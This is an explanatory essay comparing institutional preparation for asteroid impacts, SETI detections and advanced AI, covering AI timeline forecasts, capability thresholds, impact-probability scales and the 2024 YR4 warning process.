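# Preparing institutions for foreseeable events with no known date: planetary defence, SETI and advanced AI

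## Events that can be foreseen but not dated

A forewarned event is one that institutions know to be possible and can prepare for before knowing whether or when it will occur. Examples include an asteroid impact on a populated region and the detection of a signal from extraterrestrial intelligence. Many people who work on artificial intelligence also count the arrival of AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything. Astronomers have spent decades building standing arrangements for asteroids and signals, such as danger scales, contact lists, rules about checking before announcing, and rehearsals. AI developers and governments have begun to build theirs only in the last few years, and there is less agreement about what they are preparing for.

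Forewarned events, which can be foreseen but not dated, fall between scheduled events and surprises that nobody imagined. The flyby of the asteroid Apophis is a scheduled event. On 13 April 2029 it will pass about 32,000 kilometres from Earth, closer than many satellites, and Romana Kofler points out in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the UN has already proclaimed 2029 a year of asteroid awareness around it. Nobody could have drawn up a procedure for a surprise that nobody imagined. Institutions can write one for a forewarned event today, though they may need it next month or not for decades.

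An event can be foreseeable even if it is far off. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from a survey of experts that they did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that a catastrophe should not be ignored just because it is distant.

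### Whether, when and in what form

Such an event is uncertain in three ways: whether it will happen, when, and what form it will take. These uncertainties vary independently, and an arrangement that copes with one may not help with another.

| | Whether | When | In what form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of a particular known asteroid | A calculated probability | Known to the day | Size and place of impact uncertain within limits | Space agencies, given years of warning |
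| Detection of extraterrestrial intelligence | Unknown, with no past case to count from | Unknown | A radio signal, a structure around a star, or something else | Searchers, by looking more or less |
| Advanced AI | Most experts expect it this century | Estimates run from 2027 to after 2065 | Disputed, down to the definition | The developers, and governments |

For a known asteroid, the date is the most certain part of an impact prediction. After tracking the object for several nights, astronomers can compute its orbit well enough to say on which day it will cross Earth's path near Earth. They are less certain how far along its orbit it will be at that moment. Its possible positions form a long, thin region, and the impact probability is roughly the fraction of that region that Earth blocks. More observations shorten the region.

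All this holds only for known asteroids. Undiscovered ones have a long-run rate of impact but no date, so survey telescopes in effect put dates on hazards that had none.

Nobody has ever confirmed a detection in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence by astronomical observation, so there is no rate from which to estimate when one will come. Finding nothing in one patch of sky reveals little about the chance of a detection next year. It is also unknown what form a technosignature, the astronomers' term for observable evidence of alien technology, would take. *New SETI Protocols* (Cooper and Hanks, 2025) describes a burst of narrowband radio waves, which a second observatory could try to pick up. It also describes a pattern in telescope data that resembles a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy. Several teams would check that pattern by analysing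 the same data again.

The form of the event may be hardest to pin down for AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six events that people treat as one when they speak of "timelines". They include the first system with some particular ability, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. These events could be months or decades apart.

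AI also differs from the other two cases in that people are building it. A forecast about AI may lead a government to slow development or a rival company to hurry, whereas calculating an asteroid's path does not change it. Anyone forecasting AI is therefore partly predicting how readers will respond to the forecast.

### The asteroid institutions

The early asteroid surveys were called Spaceguard, after a fictional warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973). In 1998, at the urging of the US Congress, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) that are wider than a kilometre. In 2005 Congress extended the task to objects as small as 140 metres wide. NASA reached the first goal around 2010 but has not reached the second.

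On 15 February 2013, an object about 20 metres across exploded in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring some 1,500 people, most of them through flying glass. No survey had found the object, which came from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot observe. A subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space happened to be meeting in Vienna that week. It was already considering a plan for an international response to asteroid threats, which a group of experts had been working towards for more than a decade. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in December 2013. It is hard to tell how much the airburst sped up the endorsement, but because the plan already existed, the delegates did not have to devise one in a state of alarm.

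It led to two bodies, neither of which can order governments to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) coordinates observations and issues impact warnings. Its members join voluntarily, and recent signatories range from India's space agency to a single observatory at Santa Maria de Montmagastrell in Spain. IAWN says that in an emergency it would act as a hub, passing information to governments to help them work out the consequences and plan a response. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together 20 space agencies and recommends what to do in space, such as whether to send a spacecraft to knock the object off course.

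The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), where Kofler works, serves as SMPAG's secretariat and passes IAWN's warnings to member states. The UN founded it in 1958, long before it took on these tasks. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. That office runs the programme that funds searches and orbit calculations, and it helps the US government prepare for an impact. According to Kofler, the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a warning to all UN member states was 2024 YR4, in January 2025. Until then, the system had been used only on invented cases.

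### The SETI committee

The SETI arrangements began with the searchers. According to Cooper and Hanks, Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct in 1985 that included public reporting, international consultation and diplomatic immunity for any aliens who visited in person. John Billingham of NASA took up the idea. He chaired the SETI Committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, an association of spaceflight specialists, and called a special meeting at the 1987 International Astronautical Congress in Brighton. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat, then combined the proposals into one text. The Academy adopted it in 1989 as the Declaration of Principles, a set of voluntary rules for what to do after a detection, and revised it in 2010 and 2026.

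At the end of 2025 the committee had just over 90 members from 14 countries and was chaired by the radio astronomer Michael Garrett, who concedes that it has no enforcement power. The committee made the latest revision to the Declaration partly because many groups without a background in astrophysics had begun to discuss the subject, and it did not want outsiders telling it how to proceed. No government asked for the Declaration, and SETI has had no event comparable to an asteroid airburst that would prompt governments to ask.

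### Russell's message

The comparison between AI and events of this kind goes back at least to November 2013, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. As he recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019), he offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. They included a catastrophe that kills everybody, such as an asteroid impact, a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and the invention of superintelligent AI, which he argued would be the biggest. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction, whereas the reaction to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". For a later talk, he illustrated the contrast with an email exchange in which humanity answers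 the aliens' warning with an automatic out-of-office reply.

The idea reached a wider audience in April 2014, in an article that Russell wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In The Independent's version, headed *Stephen Hawking*, aliens announce that they will arrive "in a few decades" and humanity promises to leave the lights on. Tegmark (2023) later used an asteroid instead of aliens. He wrote that people would probably launch a mission to deflect an asteroid, but have responded to the prospect of uncontrolled superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation.

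The comparison is hard to answer as a complaint about lack of effort. Thirty to fifty years is vague, but nobody who received that email would wait for a more precise date before preparing. The comparison is much weaker as a description of AI, because the email removes most of the difficulty. The sender knows the facts, everyone can read the message, and its arrival settles whether the event will happen. With AI there is no such message, and those who expect superintelligence infer it from trends that other competent people interpret differently.

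Russell also notes that AI, unlike aliens, is "something over which we have some say". Humanity could only prepare for the aliens, but it can also delay AI, redirect it or decide against it. Some of the people who would have to prepare for AI are also developing it.

### Capability thresholds and forecasts

Because nobody knows when AI will reach a given level of ability, developers have tied many of their preparations to the abilities themselves. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which specified safeguards, reports or restrictions are due to take effect. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or the ability to do an AI researcher's job. Developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do at each one, in frontier safety frameworks.

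With a threshold in place, the date matters less, because the safeguards are due when tests show that a model has reached the threshold, whether that happens in 2027 or 2050. But safeguards take time to build, so a developer who waits for the test result before starting on them starts late. Forecasts therefore still matter, and in late 2026 they differ by decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports some of the later forecasts, made in April and May by a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The panel was asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.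 The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 2047. Both medians fall within the window in Russell's email, which runs from 2043 to 2063 if counted from the Dulwich talk.

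Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who use a different definition of AGI, expected it much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The shortest estimates came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by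 much, although they call for a pause in the same post. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the pace that METR's figures imply.

Not everyone who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts as much. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but then grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, which may or may not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. Those who expect a long wait usually argue that progress will stall between the two, for example because data from fields outside AI research is slow to collect. This seems to be the main disagreement between the short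 forecasts and many of the long ones, and METR's evidence of a faster pace inside one company does not bear on it.

Some of the spread comes from differences in timing and wording. The expert panel answered half a year before METR's report. Wording also has a large effect. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they put the same chance on the full automation of all occupations only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known faults of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about the field are over-represented among respondents.

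Even if optimists were over-represented, they still underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. An AI solution to one of the prize problems appeared in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecasting errors give only a limited reason to lean towards the earlier dates, because they concern mathematics, coding tests and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment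 and economic output by now, and a definition of AGI that covers every desk job is closer to those economic measures.

Planners cannot responsibly rely on any one of these dates. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027. Planetary defence and SETI have worked under that kind of requirement for decades, which makes their practices attractive to copy.

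Copying these practices is safe only if one knows how much of their success comes from their design, which other institutions can adopt, and how much comes from the kind of event they address. A fixed warning threshold for asteroids may succeed because the people who set it agreed on a number beforehand and so avoided an argument during a crisis. It may equally succeed because asteroids do not evade detection, astronomers on several continents can check the same orbit, and nobody profits from getting it wrong.

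## How a danger or a discovery is graded

Astronomers grade threatening asteroids on two scales, the Torino scale for the public and the Palermo scale for specialists. Both start from the impact probability. Researchers who search for alien life have built scales too, though they have no calculated probability to start from.

### From an orbit to a probability

Each observation of an asteroid gives its position against the background stars, with a small error. A computer program finds the orbit that best fits all the positions. Many slightly different orbits fit almost as well, and together they form the uncertainty region.

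*A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) can calculate an impact probability from that region. Its Sentry-II program draws 10,000 "virtual asteroids" from the region, picking orbits that fit the observations well more often than those that fit poorly, and follows each for 100 years. Wherever some of them pass within about 15 million kilometres of Earth, the program searches for orbits that end in a collision. The impact probability is the share of the region that these colliding orbits occupy, weighted by how well each orbit fits the observations.

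The most direct way to find that share is to count. If 13 virtual asteroids in every 1,000 hit Earth, the probability is 1.3%. Counting works badly for rare events, because a sample of 10,000 will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million impact. Sentry-II avoids this problem by adding an imaginary observation, of the asteroid hitting Earth, to the real ones. If the real observations are compatible with a collision, the fitting program normally finds an orbit that fits both. Separately built programs agree well. *NEOForCE* (2025) reports that its program found nearly all the possible impacts on Sentry-II's list with probabilities above one in ten million, plus several below one in a million that Sentry-II had not reported.

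*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) explains that the region of possible positions for 2024 YR4, the asteroid that set off the first UN-wide warning, had little width, so a straight line is a fair simplification. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line that crosses Earth, which is 12,756 km wide. If the line is about 981,000 km long, Earth covers 1.3% of it, and that is the probability of impact. New observations then shorten the line to about 411,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If the line shortens a little more, it may no longer reach Earth, and the probability then drops to zero.

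The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. Halving the line of possible positions doubles the impact probability if Earth is still on it. But Earth will still be on it only about half the time, so on average the probability doesn't change, and a rise doesn't predict a further rise. The first estimates for 2024 YR4 were around 0.05%. Reaching 3.1% from there takes about six doublings, so only about one in sixty such asteroids should get that far. The rest drop off the list earlier, and few people outside astronomy hear of them.

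Astronomers use a bell curve instead of a uniform line because the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the region than at its ends. The calculation can be shown with asteroid 2024 YR4, which by mid-2025 could still hit the Moon but not Earth. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures. The best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from Earth's centre in the uncertain direction, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to pass between 257,870 and 260,500 km. About 4.2% of the bell curve falls in that window, close to the published probability of 4.3%. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, the estimate became 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, which put the window 28 standard deviations away.

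### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the Torino scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in Turin in 1999. The scale combines an impact's probability and energy into one whole number. The table condenses NASA's wording.

| Level | Chance of collision | Damage if it hits | Who should pay attention |
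|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | Rarely any | Nobody |
| 1 | Extremely unlikely | Not specified | Nobody beyond routine tracking |
| 2 | Very unlikely | Not specified | Astronomers |
| 3 | 1% or more | Local destruction | Astronomers; also the public and officials if under 10 years away |
| 4 | 1% or more | Regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain | Regional devastation | Astronomers, critically; governments may need plans if under 10 years away |
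| 6 | Serious but uncertain | Global catastrophe | As for level 5, but if under 30 years away |
| 7 | Very close pass, still uncertain | Global catastrophe | International planners, if within a century |
| 8 | Certain | Local destruction, or a tsunami | Not specified |
| 9 | Certain | Regional devastation, or a major tsunami | Not specified |
| 10 | Certain | Global climatic catastrophe | Not specified |

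The Torino Scale's current wording dates from 2004. Rayl (2005) recounts in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* that critics had complained the original frightened people. Level 1 had covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers took this to mean that the object needed further tracking, but Binzel found that members of the public thought scientists were worried. Levels 2 to 4 had been labelled "meriting concern". The revisers kept the calculations and colours but rewrote the descriptions. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and the text for levels 1 to 4 now adds that new observations will probably return the object to level 0. Binzel had also followed the criticism of the US terrorism alert system, which gave a colour without telling people what to do, and he added guidance on when the public and officials should take notice.

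An asteroid tested the new wording almost at once. In December 2004 astronomers calculated that 2004 MN4, now called Apophis, might hit Earth in April 2029. The probability peaked at 2.7%, and since the object was more than 300 metres wide it went to level 4, still the highest rating any object has received. The alert lasted only days. It ended when astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). Old positions lengthen the observed part of the orbit, which can narrow the uncertainty region more than another week of new images would.

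Only two other asteroids have gone above level 1: 2004 VD17, which spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and 2024 YR4, which reached level 3. Under the revised guidance, an asteroid at a lower level can merit public attention when one at a higher level does not, because the time left before a possible impact also matters. 2024 YR4 merited attention at level 3 because its possible impact was less than eight years away, while Apophis did not at level 4 because its possible impact was 24 years away.

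Whole-number levels can also make small differences in probability look larger than they are. When three centres first calculated the impact probability of 2024 YR4, their results were within 20% of one another. Yet *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, records that the European and Italian results put the asteroid at level 1 and JPL's put it at level 0. A month later, as the probability approached the 1% threshold for level 3, the centres compared their data and methods. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) notes that they agreed to tolerate minor differences but to cross 1% at the same time. This spared the public a confusing split but made the three results somewhat less independent.

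### The Palermo scale

The Torino number takes no account of how soon an impact might happen, and it is zero for every object that would release less than a megaton of energy. Specialists who must decide which of many faint objects deserves telescope time need finer distinctions. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, gave them the Palermo scale:

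PS = log10[p / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(-0.8) per year

Here p is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. The background frequency, f, is how often objects hit Earth with at least that much energy. The score compares the danger from one asteroid with the background danger over the same period. A score of 0 means the two are equal, and -2 means the asteroid's danger is a hundredth of the background danger.

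At its peak, 2024 YR4 had p = 0.031 and T = 7.8. An object 60 metres wide arriving at 17 km/s releases about 8 megatons if its density is around 2.1 grams per cubic centimetre. The formula then gives f = 0.0057 per year, or one such impact every 176 years, and f × T = 0.044. Dividing 0.031 by 0.044 gives 0.70, and the score is the logarithm of this, about -0.16. That agrees with ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025), which lists every object that has ever scored above -0.50 and shows 2024 YR4's peak as the highest in two decades. The object's density is unknown, but it has little effect on the score. At 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre, a standard assumption for asteroids, the energy would be about 10 megatons and the score -0.08.

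Two early cases show that a less likely impact can score higher than a more likely one. Astronomers once gave 2000 SG344, an object about 40 metres wide, a 1-in-500 chance of hitting Earth in 2030. It scored only -2.59 because the formula assigns a fairly high frequency to impacts of that energy. 1997 XF11, which is about 1.7 km wide, scored -0.45, although its chance of hitting Earth in 2040 was only 1 in 50,000. Later data ruled out both impacts.

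The formula's comparison with the background danger is less reliable for small asteroids. Chesley and colleagues fitted f to an estimate of impact rates published in 1994. The fit gives an average of 176 years between impacts of 2024 YR4's size, but Farnocchia puts the interval at about 5,000 years. With his figure, the asteroid would have scored about +1.3, or some twenty times the background danger. Palermo scores can still be used to rank objects of similar size, but a score of 0 for a small asteroid does not reliably mean "no worse than usual".

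### Scales for claimed discoveries

SETI has had a counterpart to the Torino scale since 2000, when the astronomers Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the Rio scale at a congress in Rio de Janeiro. It also runs from 0 to 10. The score is the credibility of the claim multiplied by the significance the discovery would have if it were genuine. In the original version, significance is the sum of three scores: up to 6 points for the kind of phenomenon, up to 5 for how researchers found it and whether others can check it, and up to 4 for how close it is. Credibility runs from 0 for an obvious fake to 4/6 for a certain detection, so the maximum Rio score is 15 × 4/6 = 10.

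Tabby's Star, about 1,500 light years away, shows how a claim is scored. In 2015 astronomers reported that the star dimmed irregularly by up to 22%, and some suggested that a swarm of alien structures might be passing in front of it. Traces of engineering with no message score 1 point. A discovery made outside SETI that others can observe again adds 4, and a source inside the Galaxy but too distant for an exchange within a human lifetime adds 2, for a significance of 7. Multiplying this by a credibility of 1/6, the value for a very uncertain claim that is worth checking, gives a score of 7/6, or about 1. Observers later found that the star dimmed more in blue light than in red, which fine dust would cause but solid structures would not, and the credibility of the alien explanation fell to practically zero.

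A score of 1 for Tabby's Star was arguably too high even in 2015, since 1/6 is a generous chance for alien engineering. A group led by Duncan Forgan revised the scale in 2018, partly to address this problem. Scorers now answer questions about whether the signal is real and whether an instrument, human activity or nature could have produced it. Their answers give a number J between 0 and 10, and credibility is 10^((J-10)/2), so it falls tenfold for every two points J drops. A claim with the maximum significance of 10 now needs a J of at least 8 to score 1, and at a J of 5 it scores 0.03. On the revised scale, the score for Tabby's Star would have rounded to zero from the start.

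J is still a panel's judgement, although the new formula looks more like a probability. An impact probability is calculated from measured positions and the law of gravity, so anyone with the data can recompute it. Two careful SETI researchers can disagree about J by several points, and nobody has a record of past detections to correct them against.

James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and several colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale in 2021 for astrobiologists, who mostly look for microbes or their chemical traces. Its seven levels grade confidence in a detection and leave out its significance. Level 1 is the detection of a possible sign of life. Researchers reach level 2 by ruling out contamination, level 3 by showing that life could produce the signal in that environment, and level 4 by ruling out every known non-biological source. Level 5 requires a second,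 independent sign of life. Level 6 requires observations that exclude explanations proposed since the announcement, and level 7 requires follow-up observations of behaviour predicted for life there.

One objection is that research seldom climbs the levels in order. After a team reported phosphine, a possible sign of life, in the clouds of Venus in 2020, scientists argued at the same time over whether the gas was there at all (level 1) and whether volcanoes could have made it (level 4). The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues raised a deeper problem in 2023. They argued that ruling out all known non-biological sources gives little assurance if scientists have not yet thought of the right one. That is quite likely on a poorly understood planet, and studying the known sources cannot show how likely. The scale usefully records which checks researchers have done, but a level cannot be converted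 into a probability that the claim is true.

### How many warnings come to nothing

The Torino and Rio scales both make scorers judge how likely something is separately from how much it would matter. Otherwise, people easily mistake a claim with enormous consequences for a probable one. The Torino scale also settles the public wording before anyone knows which asteroid it will describe. Binzel said that with his scale "the interpretation is all done ahead of time", so a reporter can look up the level without waiting for a scientist to explain it.

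A low threshold brings many false alarms. If astronomers calculate the probabilities correctly, 99 of every 100 warnings issued at 1% will end with no impact. There is a 90% chance that ten such warnings will all end without an impact, and it would take 69 to make at least one impact more likely than not. Binzel complained that when a 1-in-50 chance of impact drops to zero, many reporters write that astronomers made a mistake. His working group had discussed keeping possible collisions secret until more data came in, but decided that astronomers should publish after a few days of checking and accept the criticism.

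There have been too few warnings to test the 1% figure by counting impacts. But within months, astronomers can test the uncertainty region used to calculate it, by checking whether an asteroid is where they predicted from its earlier orbit. When the Webb telescope found 2024 YR4 again after eight months, the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position.

The same arithmetic gives the expected rate of warnings. If asteroids of 2024 YR4's size hit once in 5,000 years, and each impact comes with 99 false alarms, then a 1% warning for that size should occur about once in 50 years, the figure Farnocchia gives. Ten-metre asteroids hit about once a decade. If surveys found all of them years ahead, astronomers would see about ten 1% cases a year. Surveys find only a small fraction today, but Borzych reports that two new observatories alone should discover about ten times as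 many near-Earth objects as current surveys. Most ten-metre objects would rate Torino level 0 because they carry too little energy to rate higher.

Small asteroids also fade quickly, which can leave a false alarm unresolved. De Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical ten-metre object on 2024 YR4's orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes at the start of February 2025, when its impact probability was above 1%. The real asteroid stayed visible long enough for its probability to fall sharply later that month. Only the Webb telescope could have followed the smaller object into March and ruled out the impact.

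## Who is told about a dangerous asteroid: the case of 2024 YR4

Once an asteroid's impact probability passes 1%, people outside astronomy should be told. Between 2015 and 2017, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) worked out whom to notify and who would notify them. They first used this arrangement in January 2025, for 2024 YR4. The timing was awkward because the case overlapped with the Christmas holidays, wildfires in California and the first days of a new US administration.

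### Three thresholds

In their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), IAWN and SMPAG proposed three thresholds to a UN subcommittee.

| What should happen | Impact probability | Size of object | Time to possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Under 20 years |
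| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Under 50 years |

The two groups chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people and warning them too late. They also chose it because individuals and governments can understand the number, and because a warning would show that IAWN was functioning. They set the 10-metre limit because most objects above that size could send an air blast or fragments to the ground. They set the 20-metre limit after the Chelyabinsk airburst, in which a slightly smaller object did surprising damage.

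Space missions have a lower probability threshold than ground preparations because a spacecraft sent ahead to inspect the asteroid may take years to build and years more to arrive. The two groups defended the 10% threshold for ground preparations by arguing that planners need a "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth's surface along which the asteroid could fall, and that a probability of 10% makes one possible. But astronomers could identify the corridor for 2024 YR4 at 1.3%. The cost of preparing is a better argument for 10%, since nine out of ten asteroids with that probability of impact will miss.

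SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) repeats the numbers but applies them only after astronomers have verified the data. They are not binding, and Borzych describes them as guidance.

### The chain on paper

Three centres calculate impact probabilities: JPL's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California, ESA's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre near Rome, and NEODyS, also in Italy. Each has its own methods, but all three work from the positions that observatories send to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. Comparing their results can therefore reveal a fault in one centre's software or assumptions, but is less likely to reveal a bad observation that all three have accepted.

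In the United States, NASA Policy Directive 8740.1 governs the next step, which is notifying other government offices. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) describes the procedure. NASA's administrator notifies offices in order of priority, beginning with the National Security Council, the White House science office and the National Military Command Center. The State Department comes after two more military commands. The administrator notifies the Department of Homeland Security only if the impact would affect US territory. NASA uses both email and telephone, and checks the contact list once a year. It sends a formal notice only after analysts have validated the early probabilities, although anyone can look up the calculations online before then.

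Internationally, IAWN's coordinating officer writes to the chair of SMPAG and to UNOOSA, which passes the warning to UN member states. In 2025 the coordinating officer was Kelly Fast, who was also NASA's acting planetary defence officer, so the same person sent the American and the international notices. The recipients at SMPAG and UNOOSA were already permanent observers on IAWN's steering committee. The officials involved knew one another and could move quickly, but a few absences could have slowed the whole process.

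### From discovery to 1%

A half-metre survey telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. The Minor Planet Center's software listed it for checking. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed it within hours, as did an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26-centimetre reflector. The software named the asteroid without human involvement, less than twelve hours after the first detection.

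The three centres soon found a small chance of impact on 22 December 2032. JPL confirmed on 29 December that the asteroid was at Torino level 1 and told NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office two days later. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back to level 0 within days, so the office had no reason to treat this one differently.

Interest spread partly through friends and colleagues. On 14 January Rusty Schweickart of the B612 Foundation, a private group that works on asteroid hazards, alerted the astronomer Andy Rivkin, who later requested time on the Webb telescope. On 17 January orbit specialists and observers set up an informal Slack channel because email was too slow. Micheli (2025) recalls in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that by the end of January the asteroid had become too faint for most amateurs, and that telescopes with ten-metre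 mirrors later had to take over. IAWN helped the users of these large telescopes divide the work. It wanted two or three telescopes observing in each period, because a single one might have an undetected bias and more would waste time on the same object.

By the third week of January, JPL put the probability of impact at about 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. The centres compared data and agreed on 27 January that the probability had passed 1%.

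### Three days of notices

At 8:56 p.m. Washington time on 28 January, Fast sent NASA's leadership an email that included the sentence "This is not an exercise." A minute later she emailed the White House science office, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Space Force and the State Department, among others. FEMA, which is part of Homeland Security, received a notice even though the United States was not among the places at risk. NASA's acting administrator held a call with several agencies the next morning, and Fast wrote to a longer list of agencies that afternoon.

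IAWN issued its warning at 9:23 that evening, 29 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gives an impact probability of 1.3% and a size of 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage up to 50 km from the impact. It describes the impact corridor as running from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to the Arabian Sea and South Asia. It twice misnames the asteroid "2025 YR4". IAWN also told governments that the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall below 1%. On 30 January UNOOSA sent the warning to all 193 member states.

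The UN circular went out three days after agreement on the 1% chance of impact. That was fast enough with almost eight years to go, but it would be far too slow for an object that astronomers find a day before it hits, and 2024 YR4 did not test that case. The National Science and Technology Council had considered it in 2021. Its working group clarified that NASA need not wait for White House approval before telling other agencies, particularly when only hours remain. It also suggested that officials begin with a call among federal emergency managers and then agree on public messages over a standing conference line. These steps would inform federal agencies, but the group said less about how to alert another country in time.

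### SMPAG decides to wait

2024 YR4 had probably also met SMPAG's threshold, although its estimated size range of 40 to 90 metres included sizes below the required 50. SMPAG's steering committee discussed the asteroid by video at the end of January, and the full group met in Vienna on 5 and 6 February. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), members concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". They planned to reassess the asteroid when it faded from view, around the end of April, or sooner if the danger grew. In exercises, planners had usually started much earlier.

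NASA had reasoned the same way. New observations were coming in every few days and would most likely show that there was no danger, and in Borzych's account planning could start in May "with little lost time". This is only partly convincing. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027, well before its next pass by Earth in 2028, but the team's leader, Brent Barbee, said that nobody could get such a mission ready in time. Waiting until May would have used up three months of a ten-month schedule that was already too short. In October 2025, SMPAG's chair, Detlef Koschny, said that starting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging but not necessarily too late, according to meeting notes from IAWN (2025).

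Waiting was reasonable at an impact probability of 1 or 2%, and it turned out well. But crossing the threshold led to a discussion, whereas the thresholds paper had called for mission planning to start. Whether SMPAG would have acted faster at 8% is unknown.

### The peak and the all-clear

IAWN's steering committee met on 4 February and set rules for further notices, according to its minutes (IAWN, 2025). IAWN would write again if the probability of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. Governments would therefore not get a new letter every time the calculation changed. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, which was too low to trigger a notice, so governments that relied only on the UN circular still had the earlier figure of 1.3%.

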